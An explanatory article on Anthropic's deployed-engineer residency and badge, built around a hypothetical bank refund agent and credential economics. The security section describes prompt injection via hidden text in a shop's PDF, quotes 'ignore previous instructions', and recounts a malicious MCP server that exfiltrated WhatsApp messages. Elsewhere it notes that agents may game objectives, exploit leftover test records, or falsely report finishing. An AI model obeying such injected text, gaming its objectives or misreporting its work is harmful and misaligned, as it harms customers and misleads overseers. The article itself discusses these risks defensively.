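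The agent needs to read the payment record, the customer's complaint, the shop's evidence and the bank's refund rules. The only thing it needs to write is a draft in the case file. The engineer therefore limits its reading to the dispute it is working on and gives it no tools for issuing refunds, blocking cards or emailing shops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the mistake of giving a calendar bot access to everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person using it.

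She would probably make the connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to other software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon now support it. A company with three models and ten systems might otherwise have to write 30 separate connectors. With MCP, developers make each model's application and each system compatible once, which is 13 jobs.

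The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three main parts. The host is the application that runs the agent, keeps the full conversation and enforces the bank's permissions. A server is a program that gives access to one system, such as the payment records, and offers specific tools, such as looking up a payment. The host creates a separate client for each server, and the client carries messages between the two.

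Suppose the agent needs the date of a payment. The model writes a structured request that names the look-up tool and gives the payment's reference number. The client sends the request to the server, which finds the payment and returns the date and amount. The host adds these details to the text the model is using. If the model also needs a delivery record, it can request one through another server. Neither server receives the whole conversation or has access to the other.

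The protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), announced a new version in July. Each request now contains everything a server needs to answer it, so a busy bank can run several copies of a server and let any of them reply. The message header includes the name of the requested tool, so the bank's network can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest. A server can also ask the user for confirmation before it acts, and the client then resends the original request with the answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to check with people before a query deletes data.

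Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. One project can download a kit many times, so the number of users must be far smaller, but a new engineer can still expect to encounter the protocol often. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. The directory is unlikely to include one for a bank's ageing dispute system, so the engineer might have to write it herself. Anthropic is also previewing a way to connect Claude to servers inside a private network without exposing them to the public internet. Administrators can authorise a connection once for the whole organisation and give access through existing staff groups, so they could let the disputes team use the payment records without opening them to the marketing department.

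The protocol doesn't make these connections safe by itself. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, warns that many implementations never check who is making a request, and that a server the bank already trusts can often gain new abilities without anyone's approval.

One of its examples shows why keeping servers apart is not enough. Researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server had no access to the genuine one, but it could put instructions in its own tool descriptions, which the model read. Those instructions made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The malicious server had shown a harmless description at installation and added the instructions only after its second use. The July version of the protocol tightened some authorisation rules, but the bank still has to decide which servers to trust and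 watch them for changes.

An engineer can practise most of this in a classroom with a sample database. But the protocol's maintainers found that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. In a bank, that could mean persuading the department in charge of payment records to give software a login. The engineer might also find that half the shops send their evidence as crooked scans, which a sample database is unlikely to include.

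### Testing on past cases

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Early changes to an agent usually have large effects, so a small test can detect them. As the improvements become smaller, the engineer needs more cases. Suppose she collects 400 closed disputes.

She needs a correct answer for each dispute and can't just copy the bank's old decisions, because some of them were wrong. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. She could ask two experienced clerks to judge each dispute again without showing them the original decision.

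She also has to keep the answers away from the agent. A closed file may contain the letter sent to the customer with the result. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining records left over from earlier attempts. The agent should therefore see only what the clerk had on the day of the decision.

The cases need to include disputes the bank should refund, disputes it should refuse, and some with too little evidence to decide. If every customer in the test deserved a refund, an agent that always recommended one would score 100%. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude, so it included both questions that required a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple.

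Ordinary code can check whether the agent recommended the right refund. Another AI model can judge whether the written explanation follows from the evidence, as long as people check its marking against their own. Anthropic advises marking what an agent produces rather than the exact steps it took, since agents often find valid approaches the test's designers didn't expect. Tests should also confirm that the draft is in the case file, because an agent can report that it has finished when it hasn't.

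A low score can also come from a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on a test called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including marking that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed them and ran the model in a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic finds such faults by reading the full record of what the agent did. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, similarly concluded from helping more than 50 companies that testing tools push teams towards ready-made measures and fully automated marking before they have looked at their own data. A general helpfulness score, for example, would give the bank little evidence of whether it was refunding the right people.

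Suppose the agent gets 368 of the 400 disputes right, or 92%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.027

The agent succeeded in 92% of the 400 cases. If those cases are a random sample of the bank's disputes, its true success rate is probably between 89.3% and 94.7%. This range accounts only for chance in which cases she drew. If she left out the messiest files, the true rate could be much lower.

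At 2,000 disputes a week, a 92% success rate means 160 wrong drafts. If the clerks catch them all and take 30 minutes to redo each one, they use up 80 of the 600 hours saved. The remaining saving of 520 hours no longer looks worthwhile once the engineer separates the results by type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Cases | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the card | 160 | 154 | 96% |
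| Goods never arrived | 120 | 113 | 94% |
| Shop charged twice or charged the wrong amount | 80 | 77 | 96% |
| Subscription charged after cancellation | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All disputes | 400 | 368 | 92% |

The agent is poor at subscription disputes. The test included only 40 of them, so its true accuracy on these disputes could be from about 45% to 75%. Even at 75%, one draft in four would be wrong. The bank could leave these disputes to the clerks and use the agent for the rest, where it got nearly 96% right.

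The agent's reliability is harder to judge on rare cases. Perhaps eight of the 400 involve a customer whose relative has been stealing from her, and the agent gets all eight right. An agent that failed on 31% of such cases would still get all eight right about one time in 20. The engineer should either find more of these cases to test the agent on or send all such cases to a specialist.

The agent may also answer the same case differently on different days. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which gives it about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Two bank customers with the same complaint should get the same answer, so the engineer needs to run each case several times.

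Testing is probably the step a short course can teach best, because the methods are much the same everywhere. The course is less likely to prepare the engineer for experts who disagree. If two senior clerks decide one dispute in ten differently, the bank has no settled rule for the agent to follow. She can point this out, but someone with authority over refunds has to make the rule.

### The security review

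The shop's evidence is probably the biggest danger. A dishonest shop could send a delivery note as a PDF and hide an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, for any AI model to recommend refusing the refund. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent would read it and might follow it.

Security specialists call this prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the similar example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to get an interview. He explains that a language model predicts the next piece of text and has no built-in boundary between its instructions and the document it is reading. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by separating commands from data, but he thinks they may never be able to prevent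 prompt injection in the same way. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't work well, because an attacker can reword them.

David C recommends using ordinary software rules to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. One rule is that a model handling someone's text should have no more access than that person has. While the agent reads the shop's PDF, it shouldn't be able to open other customers' accounts. The engineer could divide the work between two agents. One would read the PDF and fill in a form with the delivery date, address and tracking number. The other would draft the recommendation from the form, without access to the PDF.

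Restricting access in this way, which security specialists call least privilege, doesn't protect the recommendation, because an agent that can't move money can still advise the clerk to refuse a valid claim. The shop could also lie about the delivery date without using hidden text. The clerk should therefore see the original evidence beside the draft, and the system could check the tracking number with the delivery company.

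The reviewers will also want logs of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it wrote. David C points out that attackers usually need several attempts, so a series of failed tool requests can be an early warning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to alter their own logs. The bank has to protect the logs from people too, because the logs will contain customers' details.

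The same agencies recommend human approval for any action that has a large effect or is hard to undo. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. At the bank, a clerk would approve every refund and refusal. Even a refusal can be hard to undo, because the customer may give up or miss the deadline for an appeal.

Approval only helps if the clerk checks the draft. After a hundred good drafts, she may accept the next one without opening the evidence. The bank could occasionally slip in drafts with known mistakes and count how many the clerks catch.

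Careless instructions can cause trouble even without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated a warning that agents may find shortcuts that technically meet an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. If the engineer told the agent to keep the number of open disputes low, it might recommend refusing claims whose evidence was slow to arrive.

The bank also needs a way to switch the agent off. The standard for agents from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches, a return to the last safe version, and secure decommissioning. Switching the agent off is only practical if enough clerks can take over its work. If the bank has moved half of them to other jobs, the rest can handle 1,000 disputes a week and another 1,000 will pile up.

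The academy's simulated projects include a security review, and instructors can easily plant a hidden instruction in a practice document. An engineer who has fallen for this trick in class will probably look for it at work. A real review also brings administrative problems. For example, the bank's form may require the name of the employee who will use each login and have no space for an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that controls designed for people do not always suit agents. The engineer may need the bank to change its rules, and 12 weeks may not be long enough for that.

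### Release in stages

The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and independence at first, extending both as results justify it, and withdrawing them after failures. For the first two weeks, the bank's agent could draft recommendations on live disputes without showing them to the clerks, and the engineer would compare the drafts with the clerks' decisions. Next, one team could use the drafts for disputes over double charges, where mistakes cost little money and are easy to spot. If that went well, the bank could add disputes over missing goods and stolen cards.

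She should set the conditions for each stage in advance, because people who are keen on the project may be tempted to make excuses for a bad week. One condition might be that the bank goes back a stage if clerks overturn more than one draft in ten.

Live disputes reveal problems that old ones can't, such as a new kind of fraud or a large shop that has changed its paperwork. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they don't match real use. But when a team monitors a live system, problems may reach users before anyone notices them. Running the agent silently for two weeks avoids some of that harm, because no customer's refund depends on its drafts.

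Even then, the agent and the clerks could agree and both be wrong. Disputes can take months to settle because the shop can contest a refund, and many may still be open when the engineer's 12 weeks end. By then she may be able to show that the clerks accept most drafts and work faster, but not that the bank's decisions have improved.

A course can teach her to plan these stages, but it could not easily reproduce a clerk who thinks the agent will take his job and rejects good drafts, or a manager who wants to skip the first two stages because he has already promised the savings to the board.

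### Handover

Once the agent is running, a named person, rather than a shared mailbox, has to be responsible for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. At the bank, that person might be the head of disputes, who would need the authority to switch the agent off and enough money to maintain it.

The engineer also writes instructions for running the agent. They should cover which disputes it handles, what it may read, how to stop it and how the clerks should work without it. She can test the instructions by asking a colleague from outside the project to stop and restart the agent using nothing else.

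The owner then needs to keep monitoring the agent. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. The bank should also track how often clerks overturn drafts for each type of dispute. A falling rate could mean the agent is improving or the clerks have stopped checking, and the drafts with planted mistakes would help the bank tell which.

The connections need maintenance too. The July version of the Model Context Protocol marked several older features for removal after at least 12 months. If the bank's agent uses one of them, it could stop working properly in the second half of 2027. The NSA found that many popular servers are no longer maintained, and it recommends keeping an inventory of every server in use, with its version and known security problems.

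The owner should repeat the tests before changing the model. According to Anthropic, teams with good tests can upgrade in days, while those without them face weeks of checking. Suppose a new model gets 376 of the 400 disputes right, eight more than the old one, because it corrects 20 of the old model's mistakes but makes 12 new ones. Tossing a coin 32 times would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the bank can't be confident that the new model is better. If most of the 12 new mistakes involve stolen cards, the bank might prefer to keep the old one. The same test could compare Claude with a rival's model, although changing supplier would involve much more than repeating the test.

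The 400 cases will also go out of date as the refund rules change and thieves invent new frauds. The owner can keep the test useful by adding disputes in which clerks overturned the agent's draft.

In a simulated handover, the engineer can practise writing the instructions and testing a replacement model, but she can't find out whether the head of disputes will still read the transcripts six months later, or whether his successor will know the agent exists. Her 12 weeks may end before either the model or the owner changes.

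## What the badge shows about an engineer

A company that hires a Frontier Deployed Engineer in 2027 may learn little about the project she led, since her old employer will probably want to keep the details private. The new employer will have to judge her partly by the badge. How much an employer can learn from a credential depends on what the holder had to do, who judged her, how many people fail and how soon the credential expires.

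A badge holder will have led a Claude project at work for 12 weeks and passed an assessment of her practical skill. Anthropic will award the badge itself and says it trains people to the same standard of skills as its own engineers. It could check that claim by asking some of those engineers to take the final assessment and mixing their unnamed work with the residents'. If its own engineers often failed, the assessment would be measuring the wrong thing. There are no failure rates yet because nobody has finished the programme, and Anthropic has not announced an expiry date for the badge.

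### Skill gained or ability revealed

If the first badge holders turn out to be excellent, the residency may have made them so, or they may have been excellent before they arrived. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a qualification can be valuable to employers even in the second case. In his model, employers can't see how productive an applicant is, and education makes nobody more productive, but it still raises some people's wages as long as able people find it easier to get.

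Spence's example has two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit of value and the other 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less able worker *y* and the more able worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

- The less able worker ends up with 2 − *y\** if she studies and 1 if she doesn't, so she won't study if *y\** is above 1.
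- The more able worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 if she studies and 1 if she doesn't, so she will study if *y\** is below 2.

If employers set the requirement anywhere between 1 and 2, only the able workers study. Employers can then tell the able workers from the others, although nobody has learned anything useful.

The badge works as this kind of signal only if weak engineers find it much harder to earn than strong ones do. Unlike Spence's students, an engineer can't decide on her own to try for it. Her employer has to nominate her and Anthropic has to choose her, so the badge also indicates that two organisations already thought well of her. An equally good engineer whose employer doesn't use Claude can't earn it.

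Employers nominate engineers for the training, which makes it hard to find out what the training adds. If badge holders do better work than their colleagues, they may have done so before the training and been nominated for that reason.

A lottery could separate the effect of the residency from the effect of selection. Suppose 400 nominees meet Anthropic's criteria for 200 places. Anthropic chooses the residents by lot, and the other 200 lead their projects at work without its help and join the residency later. After the 12 weeks, both groups and other senior engineers at their companies take the same new practical test, marked by assessors who don't know who has had the training. Suppose the residents average 78 marks, the waiting group 70, and the other engineers 60. The residency would then account for 8 marks of the 18-mark gap between residents and their colleagues. The other 10 would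 come from selection and from the experience of leading a project, which the waiting group had too.

With groups of this size, chance is unlikely to explain an 8-mark difference. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the difference is:

15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 marks

Anthropic could also check how many of each group's systems were still in use six months later, which would be a better measure of how well the engineers do the job than another test.

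Where an engineer's ability came from may not matter to a company hiring her, but it should matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to send its own engineers to the academy. If selection explains most of the difference between engineers with the badge and those without, that company already employs the people it wants and could give them a project instead.

### What studies of certificates have found

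Researchers have run lotteries like this for people with much less experience. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reviews randomised trials of training for low-wage workers. The programmes screened applicants for ability and motivation, and researchers then randomly assigned those who passed to a training group or a comparison group. Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. Selection can't explain the gains, because both groups had passed the same screening. One of the programmes, Per Scholas in New York, prepared people for jobs and certificates in computer support. But the programmes also helped people find jobs, so the trials don't show how much of the gain came from the certificates.

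Susan Athey and Emil Palikot came closer to isolating the certificate's effect in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024). Their experiment covered more than 800,000 people who had just completed technology or business courses on Coursera, an online teaching platform. They encouraged a random group to display their certificates on LinkedIn and made it easier to do so. Everyone had already finished a course, so the encouragement couldn't have affected what they learned there. A year later, the researchers examined about 40,000 LinkedIn profiles. People in the encouraged group were 17 percentage points more likely to display a certificate and 6% more likely to report a new job. The effect on new jobs was larger among people who had started with weaker job prospects.

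That last result suggests the badge will help the academy's engineers less, because a senior programmer at Morgan Stanley already has a work history employers can look at, while many of the Coursera learners had no degree. Neither study measured how well people did their jobs afterwards, which is what a company with a failing Claude project would most want to know.

### Anthropic's examinations and courses

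The badge is the newest and most demanding of several credentials. Anthropic was already planning a similar one in early 2026, when its *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of answers about its first exam, mentioned an upcoming "Black Belt" certification for forward deployed engineers. The document suggested that people who passed the exam might be among the first to hold the new certification.

There are now four Claude certifications. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026) describes who each one is for. The fees Anthropic lists do not include discounts.

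| Certification | Intended for | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Associate – Foundations | Anyone working on Claude projects, including non-technical staff | $99 |
| Developer – Foundations | Engineers who build applications with Claude | $125 |
| Architect – Foundations | People who design and build agent systems | $125 |
| Architect – Professional | People who design and govern systems for large companies | $175 |

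Candidates have two hours, without notes or AI help, to answer multiple-choice questions, some of which describe a scenario and have several right answers. To pass, they need 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000. The testing company Pearson checks their identity and supervises the exam. In August, Anthropic expected to add a professional exam for developers by the end of the year, but its partner training site still listed only these four on 23 November.

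An exam of this kind can test whether an engineer knows that an agent needs a human to approve large refunds, but not whether she could persuade the head of refunds to spare someone for the job. Anthropic says in its announcement that it wants people to recognise the certifications as "verified expertise, not just a badge". Its *Certification policies*, which tells candidates that a certification "isn't a guarantee of your skills", is a better guide for employers.

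Two people who passed the Architect – Foundations exam have described it in detail. John Weidner, a programmer for 35 years, wrote Very Good Ventures' *Ten Days, Three Practice Runs*. He got 44 of the 60 questions right, which Anthropic scaled to 738, and he reckons one more mistake would have failed him. With 60 questions, the margin of error on his 73% is about 11 percentage points either way, so candidates this close to the pass mark pass or fail partly by luck.

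Weidner's weakest subject was Claude Code, the tool he used every working day. He concluded that the exam had revealed his blind spots, which may be right. The other candidate, itone, reported in *Lessons from the Anthropic Architect exam* scoring poorly on strong subjects and very well on weaker ones. itone gives a different explanation, that at work other software handles many of the details the exam covers. An engineer can be good at the job without remembering a setting she never has to touch. Two accounts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the exam and daily work draw on different knowledge, which is a good argument for a credential based on a project.

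About 4,000 people have completed Partner Basecamp, which is a course rather than a test. Anthropic's *Partner Basecamp* describes two days of live sessions with about two and a half hours of preparation, and mentions no examination. Participants should leave "demo-ready" and able to hold a real conversation with a customer. This aim is more modest than the residency's, since a system that works in a demonstration may be months away from production. The free online courses in Claude Academy are even less demanding, because Anthropic designs them to be accessible to a broad audience.

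Anthropic awards other badges too. People who pass a certification exam receive a digital badge to show on LinkedIn. Consultants can earn a separate badge for Claude Code, which takes a set of courses, a final project and an assessment, according to Anthropic's *Claude Partner Badge*. An employer reading a CV should therefore look for the full title, Frontier Deployed Engineer.

### How fast the certifications have grown

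Anthropic has published some totals that count people and others that count certifications. A person who passes two exams adds one to a count of people and two to a count of certifications.

| Date in 2026 | Certified consultants | Certifications issued |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 10,000 | Not given |
| July | More than 36,000 | Not given |
| August | About 75,000 | About 85,000 |
| October | Not given | More than 175,000 |

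In August, there were about 1.13 certifications for each certified consultant. At the same ratio, 175,000 certifications would belong to about 154,000 people. The true number is probably lower, because three of the four exams were new in July and people have since had time to take a second one.

The jump Millward reported in the number of companies, from nearly 2,000 in August to 46,000 in October, is harder to interpret. The October figure looks like the total membership of the Claude Partner Network. CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* reported in August that about 42,000 companies had registered with the network. If so, many of the 46,000 may have no certified staff. It is less likely that customers' employees had started taking the exams, because in November Anthropic still described them as exclusive to partners.

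Consultancies have had strong reasons to certify people quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) sets out three partner tiers, which require at least 10, 100 and 1,000 certified people. Firms also need customers who use Claude in production and other customers willing to recommend the firm publicly. Top-tier partners could take the exams free until 31 August, and Anthropic reviewed every firm's tier on 1 October. By July, ten large firms, including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, had promised a total of about 200,000, with some counting people and others counting certifications.

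The growth therefore shows that consultancies want Claude customers and that many of their staff can pass an exam. It is weaker evidence of how many of those people have built anything. To exclude people who pass and then stop using Claude, Anthropic counts a person towards a firm's tier only if she has used it in the past 90 days. But drafting an email with Claude might meet that condition.

### Cisco's laboratory and Microsoft's paper engineers

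Technology suppliers have certified experts in their own products for decades. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, launched the Cisco Certified Internetwork Expert (CCIE) in 1993. A candidate first passes a written exam, then takes an eight-hour laboratory exam in which she builds a network to a specification and finds faults in it. Before 2001 the laboratory exam took two days. She can't pass it by explaining well, because the network has to carry traffic to the right computers.

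Cisco doesn't require candidates for its CCIE certification to take a course first, so the CCIE shows what someone can do, wherever she learned it. A self-taught engineer can compete with one whose employer paid for months of classes. But the Frontier Deployed Engineer badge is available only through the residency, so a capable engineer can't skip the training and ask Anthropic to assess her.

The CCIE also gives everyone comparable work, whereas one Anthropic resident may have tidy records and a helpful legal department while another spends six weeks getting access to data. If both finish with a working agent, the second has probably shown more skill. Assessors would have to allow for that, and they might not do so consistently. But the badge can test how an engineer copes with colleagues who don't want her system, which the CCIE can't.

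Microsoft's certification worked less well. In the 1990s, people who ran Windows networks could become a Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer (MCSE) by passing a series of largely multiple-choice exams. Websites sold questions that earlier candidates had memorised, and crash courses promised the title within weeks. Employers began to complain of "paper MCSEs", who held the certificate but couldn't repair a network. Competent holders suffered too, because an employer who had hired one paper MCSE had reason to distrust the next certificate. Microsoft later made the exams harder and added simulated tasks. In 2002, a man who had sold its exam questions online pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

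Claude certifications are open to the same abuse. Weidner's scores on Anthropic's official practice exam rose to about 930, nearly 200 points above his result on the real exam. He attributed the rise partly to memorisation, because the practice exam reused its questions and he had studied screenshots of them. Anthropic has since withdrawn the practice exam. Some sites already offer supposed exam questions, although itone found some of the answers plainly wrong. Salesforce, which runs its own certifications, bans such material because it "devalues the certification for everyone". Anthropic can revoke the certification of anyone who cheats, and if several people at one partner cheat, it can act against the firm.

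An engineer can't memorise the answers to a 12-week project, but she could get more help than she admits. Anthropic can't watch a resident at work for three months the way Pearson can watch a candidate for two hours. Her colleagues might build most of the agent, and Claude might write nearly all the code. Using Claude is part of the job, so Anthropic can't sensibly forbid it. An assessor could instead question her about her decisions, such as why the agent may read one database and not another, or give her a fault to fix on the spot.

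### Anthropic as examiner

Anthropic will certify experts in a product it sells. It earns more when they install more of it, and this could affect what it rewards. If the engineer at the fictional bank advised her employer to print clearer statements instead of building an agent, that might be good advice, but she would have no system in production to show an assessor. Anthropic hasn't said whether someone like her could earn the badge.

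Cisco had the same conflict of interest, and employers still respected its CCIE certification. A supplier usually knows its product better than any outside examiner, and its reputation suffers if its certified experts fail at well-known customers. These are good reasons to trust the badge when an engineer only has to make the product work, but weaker ones when she also has to decide whether to use it at all, as forward deployed engineers often do.

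Pearson's involvement in the certifications solves only part of the problem. Pearson confirms who took the exam and under what conditions, and it receives candidates' appeals, but Anthropic investigates and decides them. Subject specialists, including Anthropic's own applied AI team, designed the questions. For the badge, Anthropic could invite examiners from companies that use several suppliers' models, and let residents pass with a well-argued case against building an agent.

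### High standards and large numbers

The target of 10,000 gives Anthropic a reason to pass more residents. The certifications give some idea of how the company behaves when it wants a credential to be hard to earn but also wants many people to earn it.

The pass mark has stayed at 720, but other rules have become easier. The first version of the exam allowed one attempt, while candidates may now take each exam up to four times in 12 months, waiting 14 days after a first failure. A certification used to last six months and now lasts 12. Holders can renew it with a free, unsupervised, open-book assessment, which they can repeat as often as they like. Anthropic said at first that passing would not affect a firm's standing as a partner, but by June the number of certified people was one of the requirements for each partner tier.

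Some of these changes are reasonable. A single attempt is harsh when luck decides close results, and a consultant with a full-time job may not have time for a supervised exam every six months. But all of the changes make it easier for firms to certify many staff and keep them certified.

A small change in how strictly Anthropic assesses residents could make a large difference to what the badge shows about an engineer. Suppose 1,000 residents reach the final assessment and 700 of them meet the standard. If a strict assessment passes 90% of those 700 and 20% of the other 300, Anthropic awards 690 badges, about 9% of them to people who don't meet the standard. If a more lenient assessment passes 98% of the first group and 60% of the second, Anthropic awards 866 badges, and that share rises to about 21%. Of the 176 extra badges, 120 go to people who don't meet the standard.

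Anthropic's best reply is that lowering the standard would be foolish. Partners can already get certifications by the thousand, so the badge is useful to them only if it is harder to earn. Firms such as Accenture and Capgemini want to show clients that their engineers stand out. Anthropic could make its promise to keep the standard high easier to believe by publishing how many residents fail, and by having the same assessors mark a few old projects each year to check whether the standard has changed.

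### How quickly the skill dates

An engineer who earns the badge in January 2027 will have trained on the Claude models of late 2026. By 23 November, Anthropic was already offering partners new courses on moving a client's system to the Claude 5.5 models and on working with Claude Fable 5.1. An engineer who has learned only how one model behaves will need to replace much of that knowledge within a year.

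Other parts of the job change more slowly. Finding out how clerks actually handle a refund, collecting fair test cases and persuading a security team to approve a login take much the same skill whichever model the agent uses. Even the courses on new models teach partners a lasting method, which is to test a model on the client's own work before switching. A badge for these skills could reasonably stay valid longer than a certification that depends on details of Claude Code.

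Google Cloud's cloud architect certification lasts two years, whereas Weidner's was due to expire after six months. He at first thought this absurd, then decided that a short period suited tools that change every quarter. Anthropic has since extended the period to a year and replaced the repeat exam with the open-book renewal. The renewal can keep people informed, but it hardly proves that they still have the skill.

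Corfield describes the residency as iterative and not "one and done", so Anthropic may intend to make badge holders renew. Renewal would be most convincing if it required evidence of a recent project and a report on whether the first one still works, though this would take everyone more work than an online quiz. If the badge never expires, employers can still check its date, and in 2029 they should probably pay more attention to what the engineer has built since earning it.

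## The consultancies, banks and drug maker in the first cohorts

The first people able to earn the badge work at five consultancies, two banks and a drug maker. The consultancies, Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey, will sell the skill to clients. Morgan Stanley, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Novo Nordisk will use it on their own systems. A badge holder at Capgemini might lead projects for four companies in a year, while one at Novo Nordisk might spend that year getting a single system to work well.

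The firms' statements give little idea of how many engineers they sent. Ramalingam of Accenture and Pajot of Capgemini both welcomed the residency in statements to Millward, but the parts he quoted include no number of engineers and no description of a project. Commonwealth Bank announced in October that some of its software engineers would take part, according to 董 in *Anthropic IPO将至，澳洲最大银行坐拥15亿澳元浮盈*, a Chinese article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

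### Five consultancies that sell the skill

In December 2025 Accenture, a consulting and technology services company, set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice devoted to Claude with its own teams and sales plans. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training, including the company's forward deployed engineers, whom Accenture calls "reinvention deployed engineers". Accenture would also offer Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers. The two companies agreed to jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new services, and to bring Claude into the workshops where Accenture's clients try out systems before installing them.

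The 30,000 people in that pledge are three times as many as the academy aims to train in total, so most of them will presumably get something much lighter than a residency. But Anthropic told Accenture's clients in December that they could use "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" to get from pilot to production "immediately". Ten months later, Shambhavi told Millward that the residency was meant to "build the bench of frontier deployed engineers" at customers and partners. The December promise was probably salesmanship, since Accenture would have had less reason to send engineers to the academy if it had already had enough people who could put Claude into production.

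The partnership's first product is for chief information officers, who run a company's technology, and includes a framework for measuring how much Claude Code improves developers' productivity. In the same announcement, Anthropic claimed that junior developers using Claude Code write senior-level code and settle into a new job in weeks instead of months, but it didn't describe any measurement behind this. Clients will therefore need to record how long their developers' work takes before they start using Claude Code, so that they can compare the results.

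Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, announced a deal with Anthropic on 6 October 2025. It would make Claude available to more than 470,000 people and work with Anthropic to certify 15,000 of them, who would help install Claude at clients and within Deloitte. The firm also planned a centre of specialists to help turn trials into production systems, according to LeadDev's *Deloitte rolls out Claude to 470,000 employees* (2025).

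Anthropic called the Deloitte deal its largest deployment at any company. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used almost the same words about Accenture, where the developers numbered only in the tens of thousands. He was probably counting Claude Code alone. Neither description shows how many people use Claude for serious work, since someone with access may never open it.

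LeadDev noted that an embarrassing incident in Australia had not deterred Deloitte. The firm's Australian business had just agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. It had used an OpenAI model in the work. Giving more staff access to Claude would not prevent a repeat, because Claude can invent references too. Someone has to design a way to catch them, such as software that looks up every citation before a person reads the draft. An engineer who has learned to test an agent on real cases should be good at this.

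Capgemini is a French technology services company. Pajot told Millward that working alongside Anthropic's engineers would improve what it delivers to clients. The trade publication CRN ranks Accenture first and Capgemini fourth on its 2026 list of 500 technology service providers. Both companies already install software for clients and have many staff who are certified or could be, so the badge would mainly help them distinguish their best engineers from the rest.

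Bain and McKinsey are better known for advising executives on strategy, and their clients have often hired another firm to build what they recommended. McKinsey has technical experience through QuantumBlack, a data analytics business it has owned since 2015, but both firms are less established as software builders than Accenture. The badge could help them persuade clients to hire the same firm for both the advice and the software.

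All five consultancies have to decide whether their engineer will lead an internal project or one for a client. An Accenture resident, for example, could build an agent that checks Accenture's own expense claims, or one for a client. A client project is closer to her normal job, and the client may pay for her time. But the client would have to accept a resident as the project's leader and let her discuss its systems with Anthropic's engineers. An internal project avoids both problems, though it would give her less practice at working with strangers. Millward reported that residents lead the work "at their organizations", which fits an internal project better, while Ramalingam's emphasis on working inside clients' operations fits a client project better.

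### Three customers that use it themselves

Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Before regulators approve a drug, they receive a clinical study report on each trial. These reports can run to hundreds of pages, and Novo Nordisk built a system with Claude that drafts them from the trial's data. In a customer story on Anthropic's website, Novo Nordisk said drafting time had fallen from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

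The ten minutes covers only the time the software takes to produce a document, and people still have to check it against the trial's results. If checking takes two weeks, the company saves about eight weeks, which is a large gain but far smaller than the headline figure suggests. Novo Nordisk supplied the number, Anthropic published it to help sell Claude, and neither had much reason to emphasise the checking.

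Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, built DevGen.AI, a well-documented system that uses OpenAI's models instead of Claude. It reads programs written in old computer languages and describes in plain English what each one does. Developers use the description to write a modern replacement. Mike Pizzi, the bank's head of technology and operations, told *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2025 that the tool had reviewed nine million lines of code since January and saved 280,000 hours.

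The bank had about 15,000 developers, so the saving comes to roughly 19 hours each over five months, or a little under an hour a week. The bank made this estimate itself, and it depends on how long the developers would have needed without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. Still, the task was well chosen, because a developer can compare the English description with the old program, and a mistake found at that stage doesn't affect any client's money.

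Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, has used Claude in CommBiz Gen AI, an assistant for business customers. It draws on more than 80 user guides and lists of common questions to answer queries such as how to cancel a scheduled payment. The bank built the assistant in six weeks with Claude 3 models supplied through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Day After AI's *Commonwealth Bank Launches CommBiz Gen AI to Streamline Business Banking Across Australia*.

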